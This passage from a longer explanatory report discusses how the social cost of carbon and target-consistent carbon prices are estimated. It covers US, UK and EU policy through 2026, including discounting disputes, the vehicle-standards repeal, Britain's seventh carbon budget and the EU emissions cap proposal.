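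This effect depends on growth staying slow or fast for decades. If good and bad years alternated, incomes in the two cases would end up similar. Climate damage may be larger in the fast-growth case because a richer world has more to lose, which would partly offset the effect. Newer models account for both points by calculating damage and the discount rate from each simulated future's own growth rate.

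### The estimates of 2022 and 2023

The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), published in 2022, is a model of this kind from the same team as the Resources for the Future projections. Each of its 10,000 runs drew a different combination of population, income, emissions, climate response and damage. With a near-term discount rate of 2%, the mean cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 was $185, and 90% of the results lay between $44 and $413.

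GIVE covers four types of damage. Deaths from changes in temperature contribute $90 of the mean, agriculture $84, energy use in buildings $9 and sea-level rise $2. Agriculture is the least certain, ranging from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263, partly because extra carbon dioxide can help crops grow. The figure for sea-level rise looks low, partly because much of that damage comes late, when discounting is strongest, and partly because the model assumes that coastal regions foresee the rise and adapt in the cheapest way, which few governments can be relied on to do.

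At the time, the US government's main figure was $51 a tonne, at a constant 3% discount rate. To trace the increase, the team started from DICE, an older model by the economist William Nordhaus, which gave $44. New climate and economic inputs, together with the new discounting method set to 3%, raised this to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80, and lowering the near-term discount rate to 2% raised it to $185.

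The lower discount rate therefore accounts for $105 of the $134 increase from the official $51, and the other changes account for $29. This split depends on the order of the steps. The changes roughly multiply each other, so an analyst who lowered the rate first would attribute about $67 to the rate and about $67 to the other changes. In either order, at least half of the increase comes from giving more weight to future damage.

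The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted much of this work in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). It used the same projections, climate model and approach to discounting, but combined three damage modules:

- The Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model, from a research group called the Climate Impact Lab, estimates losses by sector for areas smaller than countries.
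- GIVE estimates losses by sector for each country.
- A function by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner summarises published estimates of total damage at different levels of warming.

EPA averaged the results of the three modules at each of three near-term discount rates. The values are in 2020 dollars per tonne:

| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120 | 190 | 340 |
| 2030 | 140 | 230 | 380 |
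| 2050 | 200 | 310 | 480 |

The cost rises over time because a tonne emitted later enters a warmer and richer world. EPA's estimate of $190 for 2020 is close to GIVE's $185, but the match is weak confirmation because GIVE is one of the three modules behind EPA's estimate, and the other two share its remaining parts. EPA thought its values were probably too low because the models leave out most damage from changes in rainfall and extreme weather, as well as ocean acidification and abrupt changes in the climate system.

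A small change in the discount rate can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test, even when analysts agree on every fact about the climate. For example, a rule might cut emissions by ten million tonnes in 2030 at a cost of $180 a tonne, or $1.8 billion. At a 2% discount rate, each tonne avoided is worth $230, so the benefits are $2.3 billion and the rule passes by $500 million. At 2.5%, each tonne is worth $140, so the benefits are $1.4 billion and the rule fails by $400 million. The break-even rate is about 2.25%.

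### Why newer estimates differ

Some newer estimates are higher because they include losses that earlier ones left out. Bastien-Olvera, Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon*, added harm to corals, mangroves, fisheries, fish farms and seaports to an existing model. These losses came to $48 a tonne with the model's usual discounting, nearly doubling its total, and to $168 at a discount rate of 2%. GIVE leaves out most of these losses, but adding the $168 to its $185 would give only a rough total, because the two models make different assumptions about growth and damage.

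In *Meta-emulation*, Tol (2025) examined the published estimates as a group and found that their assumptions differ from those that specialists in climate impacts, discounting and risk aversion now favour. Correcting for this raised the median estimate by $29 and the 95th percentile by $139 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the increases are about $8 and $38 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

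Researchers disagree most about how long a hot year affects the economy. If heat lowers output by 0.1% for one year and the economy then recovers, the loss is small. If warming lowers the growth rate by 0.1 percentage points every year, output after 75 years is about 7% lower. Early studies could not determine which was closer to the truth. In 2015 Marshall Burke and colleagues projected large losses by assuming that a lasting change in climate affects growth in the same way as a brief change in weather. Richard Newell and colleagues later tested 800 versions of the relationship between temperature and the economy and found no statistically significant effect on global growth.

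Kopits and colleagues compared studies of this type for the United States, using the same population, income and climate inputs. Recent studies increasingly find effects that last for some years and then fade. On that basis, warming lowers US output in 2100 by 0.4% to 3.4%, a narrower and lower range than the original papers reported. The cost to the United States of a tonne emitted in 2030 is then $10 to $65, or $46 to $99 with deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke included. These figures count only losses to people in the United States, so they are not a downward revision of EPA's $230. They also leave out harm that reaches Americans through trade, investment and conflict abroad.

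Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached a far higher figure, above $1,000 a tonne, in a 2024 working paper. Most earlier studies compare countries that had unusually hot years with countries that did not, which removes anything that affects all countries at once, including any effect of the global average temperature. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how output responds to global temperature, which is more closely linked to extreme weather. But there is only one global temperature each year, so its effect is harder to separate from those of other worldwide events, such as oil shocks. Kopits and colleagues left the study out of their comparison for a similar reason. Bilal and Känzig may have found damage that other methods cannot detect, but so few independent observations do not yet justify a fivefold increase in an official price. This field has also had a prominent retraction, of a 2024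 study by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues.

### The charge of false precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued since 2013 that these models should not guide policy. He wrote that modellers can get almost any result they like by choosing the discounting parameters, and that their damage functions have little basis in theory or data. He also thought policymakers could learn almost nothing from the models about catastrophic outcomes, which he considered the main reason to act. In his view, the precision of the models' figures gives a false impression of how much is known.

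Defenders of the models have a good answer to part of this criticism. The damage functions Pindyck criticised were mostly simple curves fitted to a few early studies. Newer ones draw on large datasets of deaths and harvests, and the modellers publish ranges along with their averages. But the modellers still have to extrapolate from those data to temperatures no country has experienced, and the models still mostly leave out catastrophes.

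Pindyck's point about discounting has held up better. GIVE's 90% range of $44 to $413 applies only to a near-term discount rate of 2%. For rates from 1.5% to 3%, the ranges together run from $12 to $626, and climate data cannot show which rate is right. An official who quotes $185 without the discount rate is giving the kind of false precision Pindyck described.

A second reply is that governments cannot avoid putting some value on emissions. An agency that leaves climate damage out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect values it at zero, which is also a precise figure and almost certainly wrong. Pindyck accepted this and supported a carbon price. In 2019 he asked experts how likely very large economic losses were and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers implied a carbon price of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the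 most confident respondents. His method makes the reliance on judgement clearer, but its results were no more precise than the models'.

### Official use in the United States

In 2008, the federal appeals court for the western states made much the same argument about zero when it sent back a fuel economy standard. The Transportation Department had set the standard without putting any value on lower carbon dioxide emissions. The judges recognised that estimates varied but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero". EPA then began regularly including the social cost of carbon in its analyses.

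In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency group so that all agencies would use the same figures. The group published four values in 2010. Three were averages across DICE and two similar models, at discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. The fourth was the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent unlikely but severe damage. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a thorough update in January 2017.

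President Trump disbanded the group two months later. EPA continued to publish a figure, but tried to count only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which lowered its estimate to about $1 to $7 a tonne. President Biden revived the group in 2021, and it returned to the earlier global figures, adjusted for inflation, including the $51. In September 2023 he told agencies to consider the cost in budgets, grants and penalties as well, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Two months later the budget office lowered its recommended discount rate to 2%, and EPA's new values followed.

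In January 2025 Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its guidance. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where their governing statutes "plainly" require it, and then to do the minimum. He expected them to need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions.

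A further exception applies if a federal appeals court has held that a statute requires agencies to quantify or price emissions. The affected agencies should then consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to apply an appeals court's ruling in other cases. Agencies that do quantify emissions should still not give them a dollar value, because Clark considered the uncertainties too great. He listed future economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate among them.

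Those uncertainties are real, and Clark's complaint about misleading figures resembles Pindyck's. But Pindyck wanted a better estimate, while the memorandum leaves agencies with none. It also applies a stricter test to climate damage than agencies apply to other distant costs. Nine months later, EPA published dollar estimates of fuel costs up to 2055, and those estimates depend on several of the same unknowns.

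### The 2026 repeal of vehicle standards

In February 2026 EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for new cars and trucks. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) put the savings at more than $1.3 trillion between 2027 and 2055, with about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from chargers that people would no longer have to buy. It listed no costs, but Guillén and Chemnick (2026) pointed out in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that EPA's main analysis also contained almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel, repairs and insurance.

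EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) presents four scenarios, in billions of 2024 dollars. Savings and costs are at a 3% discount rate:

| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Savings | Costs | Net at 3% | Net at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Vehicle's lifetime | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | +89 |
| Low oil | Vehicle's lifetime | 1,340 | 1,090 | +250 | +320 |
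| Reference | First 2.5 years | 1,290 | 500 | +790 | +600 |
| Low oil | First 2.5 years | 1,340 | 420 | +920 | +680 |

The repeal's savings barely change between scenarios, but the cost of the extra fuel that less efficient vehicles burn depends on the oil price. In the reference case, crude oil costs $91 a barrel and the repeal loses $180 billion. In the low-price case, it costs $47 and the repeal gains $250 billion. A straight line between the two gives a break-even price of about $73, although this is approximate because the cases differ in other ways too. EPA defended the low price by noting that its other projections left out President Trump's policies to make fuel cheaper. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, replied that oil was trading at $106 after the start of the war with Iran. Neither point is strong evidence about the average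 price over the next three decades, so the two cases seem equally open to error.

The discount rate can also determine whether a policy shows a net loss or a net gain. Buyers save money up front on a cheaper vehicle but pay for extra fuel over many years. A 7% discount rate shrinks those later costs much more than the early savings, so a loss of $180 billion in the first scenario becomes a gain of $89 billion.

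The number of years of fuel costs that EPA counts matters most. Manufacturers told EPA that buyers will pay extra for only two or three years' worth of fuel savings. One explanation is that buyers give too little attention to fuel, in which case the later savings are a real benefit that the repeal takes away. Another is that efficient cars have hidden drawbacks, such as weaker performance, that cancel out the later savings. EPA assumes that hidden drawbacks are the full explanation in its 2.5-year scenarios and that inattention is in its lifetime scenarios. The agency thinks both play a part and describes the scenarios as bounds.

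Tsai gives the example of a car that saves $100 a year on fuel for eight years, worth about $600 at a 7% discount rate. A buyer may pay only $130 more for it but still receives all eight years of savings. The example is a fair objection to ignoring the later years completely, but it does not show that there are no hidden drawbacks.

Even a small departure from the lifetime count would change the result. Dropping fuel costs after 2.5 years removes $970 billion from the reference scenario, so the repeal would break even if hidden drawbacks canceled about 19% of that amount. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) directly estimates the drawbacks for cars and other light vehicles at $114 billion, or about 17% of the $665 billion in later fuel savings. If the same share held for trucks, the net result in EPA's reference scenario would be close to zero.

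Electricity prices are a smaller source of uncertainty. They affect how much drivers save by going electric. EPA used a projection in which data centres for artificial intelligence consume 134 terawatt-hours in 2030. The body that oversees North American grid reliability expects about 4.5 times as much. Higher demand could raise the price of charging and reduce the fuel savings lost through the repeal.

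None of the four scenarios includes climate damage, although EPA (2026) estimates in the final rule that the repeal will add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that this nearly equals the reduction EPA had predicted in 2024 from the standards. EPA counted climate and health benefits in its 2024 analysis and found that the standards would produce net gains of about $2.3 trillion. Its 2026 analysis left out both kinds of benefit and found net gains from repeal in three of the four scenarios.

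Even the most favourable scenario would become a loss if climate damage were priced at EPA's 2023 values. That scenario's $920 billion gain works out to about $110 per extra tonne emitted. If the average extra tonne is emitted in the early 2040s, then at a 3% discount rate, damage of roughly $175 a tonne at that time would cancel the gain. EPA's values for 2040, in 2020 dollars, are $170 at a 2.5% discount rate and $270 at 2%. Inflation since 2020 raises both by about a fifth, which puts them above the break-even level.

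Resources for the Future reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. In its model, repealing the standards for light vehicles raises manufacturers' profits by $864 billion by 2050 but leaves consumers $170 billion worse off, because higher fuel bills outweigh lower vehicle prices. The extra emissions cause $1.4 trillion of damage, so the net loss is about $710 billion, not counting harm from dirtier air. EPA had argued that the effect on temperature was too small compared with its uncertainty. Resources for the Future replies that many small effects add up, and that analysts should show the uncertainty instead of leaving out the damage.

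The result also depends heavily on the social cost of carbon. Without climate damage, the repeal in this model would be a net gain of nearly $700 billion, so it is a net loss only if the damage is at least half of the $1.4 trillion. The US-only costs that Kopits and colleagues estimate are between a fifth and just over two-fifths of EPA's global figure of $230. If the $1.4 trillion rests on values close to EPA's, counting only harm to Americans would therefore turn the net loss into a net gain.

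EPA based the repeal on its view that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions in order to limit climate change. It stated that it had not relied on any part of the cost analysis.

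## Setting a price or a cap from an emissions target

Governments can also set a carbon price from an emissions target instead of an estimate of climate damage. Economists call this a target-consistent price. It depends on forecasts of the cost of cutting emissions, mostly over the next 25 years, while the social cost of carbon depends on forecasts of damage as far ahead as 2300.

### From a temperature goal to a yearly limit

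Warming depends mainly on total carbon dioxide emissions over time, so a temperature goal implies a limit on that total, called a carbon budget.

If governments accept another 0.4°C of warming and expect other gases to cause 0.1°C of it, carbon dioxide can add 0.3°C. At the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the budget is about 670 billion tonnes. The world would use that up in 18 years at its present rate of about 38 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell in a straight line instead, they would have to reach zero in about 35 years.

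The IPCC's likely range for warming is 0.27 to 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, so a goal of limiting further warming to 0.3°C allows between about 480 and 1,100 billion tonnes. Officials who pick one figure from that range are also deciding how much risk of missing the goal to accept.

Science cannot settle how to divide a global carbon budget between countries. Equal shares per person would give India far more than shares based on present emissions. Britain started from a national target rather than a share of a global budget. Parliament set a target of net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes. The Climate Change Act also requires a limit for each five-year period on the way, which British law also calls a carbon budget. The latest allows 535 million tonnes from 2038 to 2042, an average of 107 million a year, compared with about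 400 million in 2023. The European Union instead sets a cap for each year, but only for the industries in its emissions trading system.

### Why the price rises at the interest rate

Under a fixed budget, a tonne cut in 2026 counts the same as a tonne cut in 2050, so the only question is when cutting it costs least. Suppose the last cuts in 2050 will cost €400 a tonne. A firm that puts off a cut today can invest the money it saves, and at 5% interest, €124 invested in 2026 grows to €400 by 2050. It is therefore cheaper to make any cut that costs less than €124 now and to postpone any that costs more. The carbon price that produces this result is:

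price today = cost of the last cuts ÷ (1 + interest rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the last cuts. The price starts at €124 and rises by 5% a year, to €151 in 2030, €246 in 2040 and €400 in 2050. Firms would gain by making cuts earlier if the price rose faster, and by delaying them if it rose more slowly.

The starting price depends heavily on the cost of the last cuts, which nobody will observe for 24 years. If that cost is €250, the right price in 2026 is only €78. The interest rate matters just as much. With a final cost of €400, the 2026 price is €197 at 3% and €79 at 7%. Starting from a target therefore does not remove the argument over discounting, but the rate now determines when to pay for cuts rather than how much weight to give future harm.

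*Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (Seshadri, 2018) derives the rule that the least-cost carbon price rises at the interest rate, and shows when it fails. The price rises more slowly if technology gets cheaper as people use it. It also rises more slowly, but from a higher starting point, if planners count the damage that warming does along the way. Learning from experience does not always justify a high starting price, because if it lowers all costs by the same percentage, as in a common type of model, the cheapest plan starts with a lower tax and leaves more cuts until later.

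### Britain's official carbon values

British officials used to value emissions by the damage they cause. A government working paper in 2002 suggested £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide, within a range of £10 to £38, according to the UK government's *Carbon valuation*. In 2009 the government switched to values consistent with its emissions targets, partly because it considered damage estimates too uncertain.

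The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) sets out the current method. Officials took the median carbon price for 2040, £326 a tonne in 2020 prices, from global model scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C. They chose 2040 because cost estimates for 2050 depend too much on technologies that barely exist, while an earlier year would miss the expensive cuts still to come. They assumed the price rises 1.5% a year both before and after 2040, which gives £264 for 2026 and £378 for 2050. The low and high values are 50% below and above the central ones.

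This growth rate is well below the 3.5% at which the Treasury normally discounts future costs and benefits. If the values had grown at 3.5%, the 2026 figure would be about £201, so the slower growth makes today's value nearly a third higher. The slower growth also favours early cuts, because a tonne saved in 2050 is worth only £166 when discounted to 2026, compared with £264 for a tonne saved now. Officials defended the flatter path by arguing that Britain's targets require more early cuts than the global path does, and that early investment would reduce later costs.

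The official range of 50% either way looks too narrow. The government's own global model gave a 2040 price of £576, above the official high value of £489, yet officials noted that £576 was within the middle half of the IPCC's model results.

Departments use these values, which nobody pays, to judge whether a policy is worthwhile, as US agencies did with the social cost of carbon. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) gives two examples. Changes to a scheme that promotes heat pumps brought £153 million of carbon benefits. Changes to a discount on poorer households' energy bills brought £70 million of carbon costs, which ministers accepted to reduce fuel poverty.

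### The seventh carbon budget

The limit of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042 comes from the Climate Change Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025). The committee, which is required by law to advise the government, recommended cutting emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. It built a path to net zero from individual measures, and generally added a technology once it could cut a tonne for less than the official carbon value. It then limited how fast each technology could spread, based on factors such as the supply of trained installers and how often people replace their cars and boilers. These limits often held back the path more than cost did.

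The committee expected the main technologies to keep getting cheaper:

| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2050 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind, per kilowatt | £1,840 | £1,120 | 39% |
| Solar panels, per kilowatt | £560 | £280 | 50% |
| Medium electric car | £23,160 | £18,050 | 22% |
| Air source heat pump | £10,900 | £7,520 | 31% |

On these assumptions, switching to electric cars and vans costs £220 for each tonne avoided in 2025 but saves £210 a tonne by 2050. The whole path costs about £4 billion a year, or 0.2% of national income, more than making no further cuts. The total of £108 billion to 2050 is 73% lower than the committee estimated in 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help 'cut household costs by £1,400'* (2025).

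The government accepted the target but put the net investment cost at 1.2% of national income, six times the committee's figure. Evans (2026), in *Q&A*, gives two reasons. Ministers relied less on cuts in flying and changes in diet, so they needed more expensive machinery to remove carbon dioxide from the air. They also expected technology costs to fall more slowly. Recent government analysis had assumed that electric cars would never be cheaper to buy than petrol ones, while the committee expected them to match petrol cars on price between 2026 and 2028. New electric cars were already cheaper on average by June 2026, so the committee's forecast on car prices was closer, though slightly cautious.

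The Climate Change Committee and the government both found that the benefits exceed the costs, but the result depends on the carbon values. The Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) puts the net benefit to 2050 at £1,580 billion with the central values and £790 billion with the low ones. Halving the carbon values therefore halves the net benefit, so avoided emissions account for all of it and the other costs and benefits roughly cancel out. In the government's assessment, avoided emissions are worth £1,495 billion and the net benefit is £865 billion. Without avoided emissions, the budget would show a net loss of £630 billion.

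Treasury guidance values each tonne at the cost of meeting the target, so the £1,495 billion does not measure avoided climate damage, although the government describes it that way. The reasoning is also partly circular, because an analysis that values every tonne at the cost of the most expensive cuts will nearly always favour making the cheaper ones. The Climate Change Committee partly dealt with this by substituting lower, damage-based values from Canada. Benefits were still at least 1.8 times costs in this and all its other tests. The government's assessment has a smaller margin because its costs are higher. It would break even at roughly 42% of the official carbon values, or about £170 a tonne in 2050, which is close to the bottom of Canada's range.

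Energy secretary Ed Miliband put the limit to Parliament on 2 June 2026. He argued that it would reduce Britain's exposure to volatile fossil fuel prices and give an early signal of the pace required (Miliband, 2026). On 23 June, opponents in the House of Lords won a vote of regret by 61 to 60, which did not block the measure. In their motion, they predicted higher energy prices and further loss of industry (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The House of Commons approved the limit the next day by 332 votes to 94 (Argus Media, *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042*, 2026).

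The vote fixed the limit, and ministers must set out in a separate plan how to meet it. The government estimates that its existing plan would cut emissions by 84% by 2040, three percentage points less than the budget requires. The Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to abandon the 2050 target that the budget is based on.

### The European Union's falling cap

The EU's trading system covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and some flights, which together produce around 40% of EU emissions. The law reduces the cap each year by a percentage called the linear reduction factor, which is 4.3% from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028. The percentage applies to a fixed historical quantity, not to the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year.

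A factor of 4.4% removes about 84 million tonnes from the cap each year. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, put the cap for the 27 member countries at 826 million tonnes in 2030, so at that pace it would reach zero in just under ten years. Someone who misread 4.4% as a share of the previous year's cap would expect about 527 million tonnes in 2040, when current law would leave almost nothing.

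On 17 July 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a slower decline after 2030:

| | Current law | Proposal | Proposal without foreign credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction factor, 2031–2035 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Reduction factor from 2036 | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Yearly fall from 2036 (million tonnes) | about 84 | about 34 | about 53 |
| Cap nears zero | 2039 | 2048 | 2043 |
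| Extra allowances, 2031–2040 (million) | – | 1,600 | 950 |

EU law requires net emissions in 2040 to be 90% below their 1990 level, but credits for cuts made in other countries can supply up to five percentage points of that. The slower path assumes the EU will buy up to 260 million such credits for the trading system. ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) explains that the Commission must report on the credit market by January 2033. If good credits are not available at a reasonable cost, the factor that applies from 2036 rises to 2.7%.

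A change to the cap in the 2040s can affect prices now, because firms can save allowances for later use. Suppose firms expect the last cuts to cost €400 a tonne. At 5% interest, the 2026 price is €212 if those cuts come in 2039 and €137 if they come in 2048, so the nine-year delay lowers it by about a third. Actual prices follow this calculation less closely, because few firms plan that far ahead and many doubt that the rules will last.

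The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) argues that keeping the current factor would be unrealistic and go further than EU climate law requires. Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026) reports that steel and chemical companies complained about the system's cost, and that ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called it an "existential risk" to key industries. Seven others, including Spain and the Netherlands, urged the Commission not to weaken the system, arguing that investors need stable rules.

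Environmental groups object that the proposal allows more pollution. WWF puts the extra emissions at 2 billion tonnes, and Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, at 1.4 billion. Graichen and colleagues find that the proposed cap for 2040 fits the EU's target, but that too many allowances would reach the market from outside the cap. Counting unused allowances from earlier years, they estimate a supply of 7.3 billion between 2031 and 2040, which is 35% more than the 5.4 billion tonnes that would be emitted on track for the target. That supply includes about a billion allowances in the Market Stability Reserve, which holds back surplus allowances, and not all of those would return to the market. Without them, the excess is about 17%.

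Their doubts about carbon removal are harder to answer. The Commission would sell 250 million extra allowances and use the proceeds to remove an equal amount of carbon dioxide from the air. In its own modelling, removal by machine costs €251 to €518 a tonne between 2030 and 2040. Graichen and colleagues assume allowance prices of €115 to €135 after 2030, so selling one allowance would pay to remove about half a tonne at best. Burning plant material and capturing the carbon would be cheaper, at €148 to €171 a tonne, but would still cost more than the sale of an allowance would raise.

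A later study offers some support to both sides. Öko-Institut's *How much CO₂ will stay?* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimates that installations in the system could still emit 159 to 231 million tonnes in 2040. The researchers say this could be only about half the proposed cap, so the EU could set a tighter one. But these emissions would still be far above zero, which suggests the Commission is right to call the current path unrealistic, unless firms save enough allowances to cover them.

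The cap was still a proposal when the study appeared in mid-November 2026. Member governments and the European Parliament must agree on a final text. Ireland chairs the governments' side of the talks until the end of 2026. In July, it wanted a deal by then, while EU leaders were aiming for the end of March 2027.

### Whether a target avoids the damage estimate

Nicholas Stern, Joseph Stiglitz, Noah Kaufman and other economists favour starting from a target because governments then don't have to guess at distant damage. Canada and Germany both use damage-based values, but the official ranges for 2050 that the Climate Change Committee cites barely overlap: £166 to £390 a tonne for Canada and £355 to £881 for Germany. Nobody can check a damage estimate for 2200. Forecasts of technology costs can also be badly wrong, as the committee's 73% revision shows, but those errors show up within years,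 and people can already check what an electric car costs.

Opponents reply that a target only hides the judgement about damage. Someone had to decide that limiting warming to 1.5°C was worth the cost and that limiting it to 1.2°C was not, and that decision makes sense only with some view of how much harm the extra warming would do. The Climate Change Committee largely concedes this, saying that target-consistent values reflect damage "indirectly", through the climate science that justified the target.

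At 2020 exchange rates, Britain's central values of £280 for 2030 and £378 for 2050 are worth about $360 and $485. EPA's damage estimates for those years are $380 and $480 at a discount rate of 1.5%, but only $230 and $310 at 2%. Britain's target is therefore about as strict as EPA's figures would justify at 1.5%. To defend the target on economic grounds, a minister must either accept a discount rate near that level, well below the Treasury's 3.5%, or believe that EPA's models leave out a great deal of damage. Both positions are defensible, but a minister can use the official values without stating either.

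The opponents are right that a target contains a judgement about damage. But a government can reasonably choose a target to limit the risk of catastrophe, which damage models represent poorly, and then use abatement costs to find the cheapest way of meeting it. The resulting price is not independent evidence that the target was worth choosing.

Whether a government sets its carbon price from an emissions target or from the social cost of carbon also matters when costs differ from the forecast. If clean technology proves expensive, a government that keeps its target must let the carbon price rise as high as needed to meet it. A tax set at the social cost of carbon would stay roughly the same, and firms would emit more. If the technology proves cheap, the price needed to meet the target falls and emissions still meet the target, while a tax set at the social cost of carbon stays in place and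 pushes emissions lower.

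## Deciding how much to do before more is known

Officials have to set a price or a cap long before anyone can tell which forecast was right, and they may not learn much by waiting. In 1979 a panel of American scientists put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Researchers still used that range almost forty years later, as Kübler (2022) notes in *Climate uncertainty, financial frictions and constrained efficient carbon taxation*. The IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. A government therefore has to decide how much to spend now and how much to leave until it knows more.

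### The average forecast and the average outcome

A tempting shortcut is to put the average forecast into a model and read off the damage. If damage rises faster than warming, the answer is too low. Suppose damage is 0.5% of output times the square of warming, and warming is equally likely to be 2 or 4°C:

damage at the average warming = 0.5% × 3² = 4.5% of output

average of the two damages = (0.5% × 2² + 0.5% × 4²) ÷ 2 = 5% of output

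The hotter outcome adds more damage than the cooler one removes, and the gap grows as the two outcomes move further apart. If warming is equally likely to be 1 or 5°C, average damage is 6.5%, although the average forecast is still 3°C.

A carbon price depends on the damage from one more tonne, so the source of the uncertainty matters too. With this damage function, that damage rises in proportion to warming. Uncertainty about how much everyone else will emit therefore leaves the average damage from an extra tonne unchanged, but uncertainty about the climate's response raises it, because if the response is strong, the world is hotter and the extra tonne also adds more heat. If the two ends of the IPCC's likely range, 0.27 and 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, were equally probable, an extra tonne would do 16% more damage on average than it would at the midpoint.

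Analysts make a similar mistake when they work out the best policy for each possible climate and then take the median. Each of those policies assumes that the government knows which climate it faces. *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks* (Gasser, Rezai and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with choosing a single policy for all 600 versions of a climate model. When policies were chosen by weighing costs against damage, the single policy reached net zero in 2041, about two decades before the median of the separate policies. Its carbon price in 2030 was $425 a tonne, higher than in 99% of the separate policies. A price that high suggests that a few very bad cases drive the result.

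The difference was much smaller for an easy target. To keep warming below 2°C with 50% confidence, the single policy needed a 2030 carbon price only 8% above the median for the separate policies. For 1.5°C, it needed a price 64% higher and had to reach net zero 35 years earlier.

### Sunk money and accumulated carbon

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty changes a decision when one of the choices is irreversible. A government that builds on wild land cannot restore it if the land later proves valuable, but if it waits, it can still build. Keeping the choice open has a value, called option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

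Acting early and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. Money spent on a carbon capture plant cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the possibility of severe warming is a reason to act early. Robert Pindyck, the critic of damage models, treats these as opposing effects and holds that the balance between them depends on the numbers.

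Charles Kolstad found in 1996 that money sunk into cutting emissions mattered more than accumulated carbon. If a government learns that climate change is worse than expected, it can make up for lost time by cutting emissions harder. Accumulated carbon constrains it only if it would then want less carbon in the air than it could reach by cutting emissions to zero. If it learns that climate change is less serious than expected, it can't recover what it spent. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that bad news arrives before serious damage does and that industry can speed up its cuts at a reasonable cost.

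*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a stylised model of the trade-off. A planner chooses the share of emissions to cut, *a*, when climate sensitivity, *S*, is uncertain:

total cost = θ × a² + α × S × (1 − a)

Here θ sets the cost of cutting emissions and α sets the damage from the rest. A planner who acts now must choose *a* using the average value of *S*. One who waits can match *a* to the true value, and saves on average:

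value of waiting = α² × variance of S ÷ (4 × θ)

Suppose θ is 20, α is 10, and sensitivity is equally likely to be 2 or 4°C. A planner who acts now cuts emissions by 75% and expects a total cost of 18.75. A planner who waits to learn the sensitivity cuts them by 50% if it is 2°C, at a cost of 15, and by 100% if it is 4°C, at a cost of 20, for an average of 17.5. Waiting therefore saves 1.25 on average, before counting any lasting harm from the emissions released in the meantime. If that harm exceeds 1.25, acting now is better. Planners have more reason to wait if they will learn the sensitivity soon and the climate changes slowly, and more reason to act now if learning will be slow and the climate could change suddenly.

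Gasser and colleagues' results show how much reversibility matters. For a target of keeping the loss of frozen soil carbon below 30% with 66% confidence, choosing a single policy instead of separate ones raised the 2030 carbon price by 138%. For a limit on the speed of sea-level rise, the price increase was small, even though that speed is also very uncertain. The speed can fall again after exceeding the limit, but thawed permafrost does not recover its carbon on any useful timescale.

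### What models with learning and risk find

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) applies a method that banks use to price financial options. Its model is a branching tree with dates at 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100 and later. At each date a planner gets good or bad news about how fragile the climate is and chooses how far to cut emissions without knowing what the next news will be. The model also separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven income over time, which standard climate models combine in one number.

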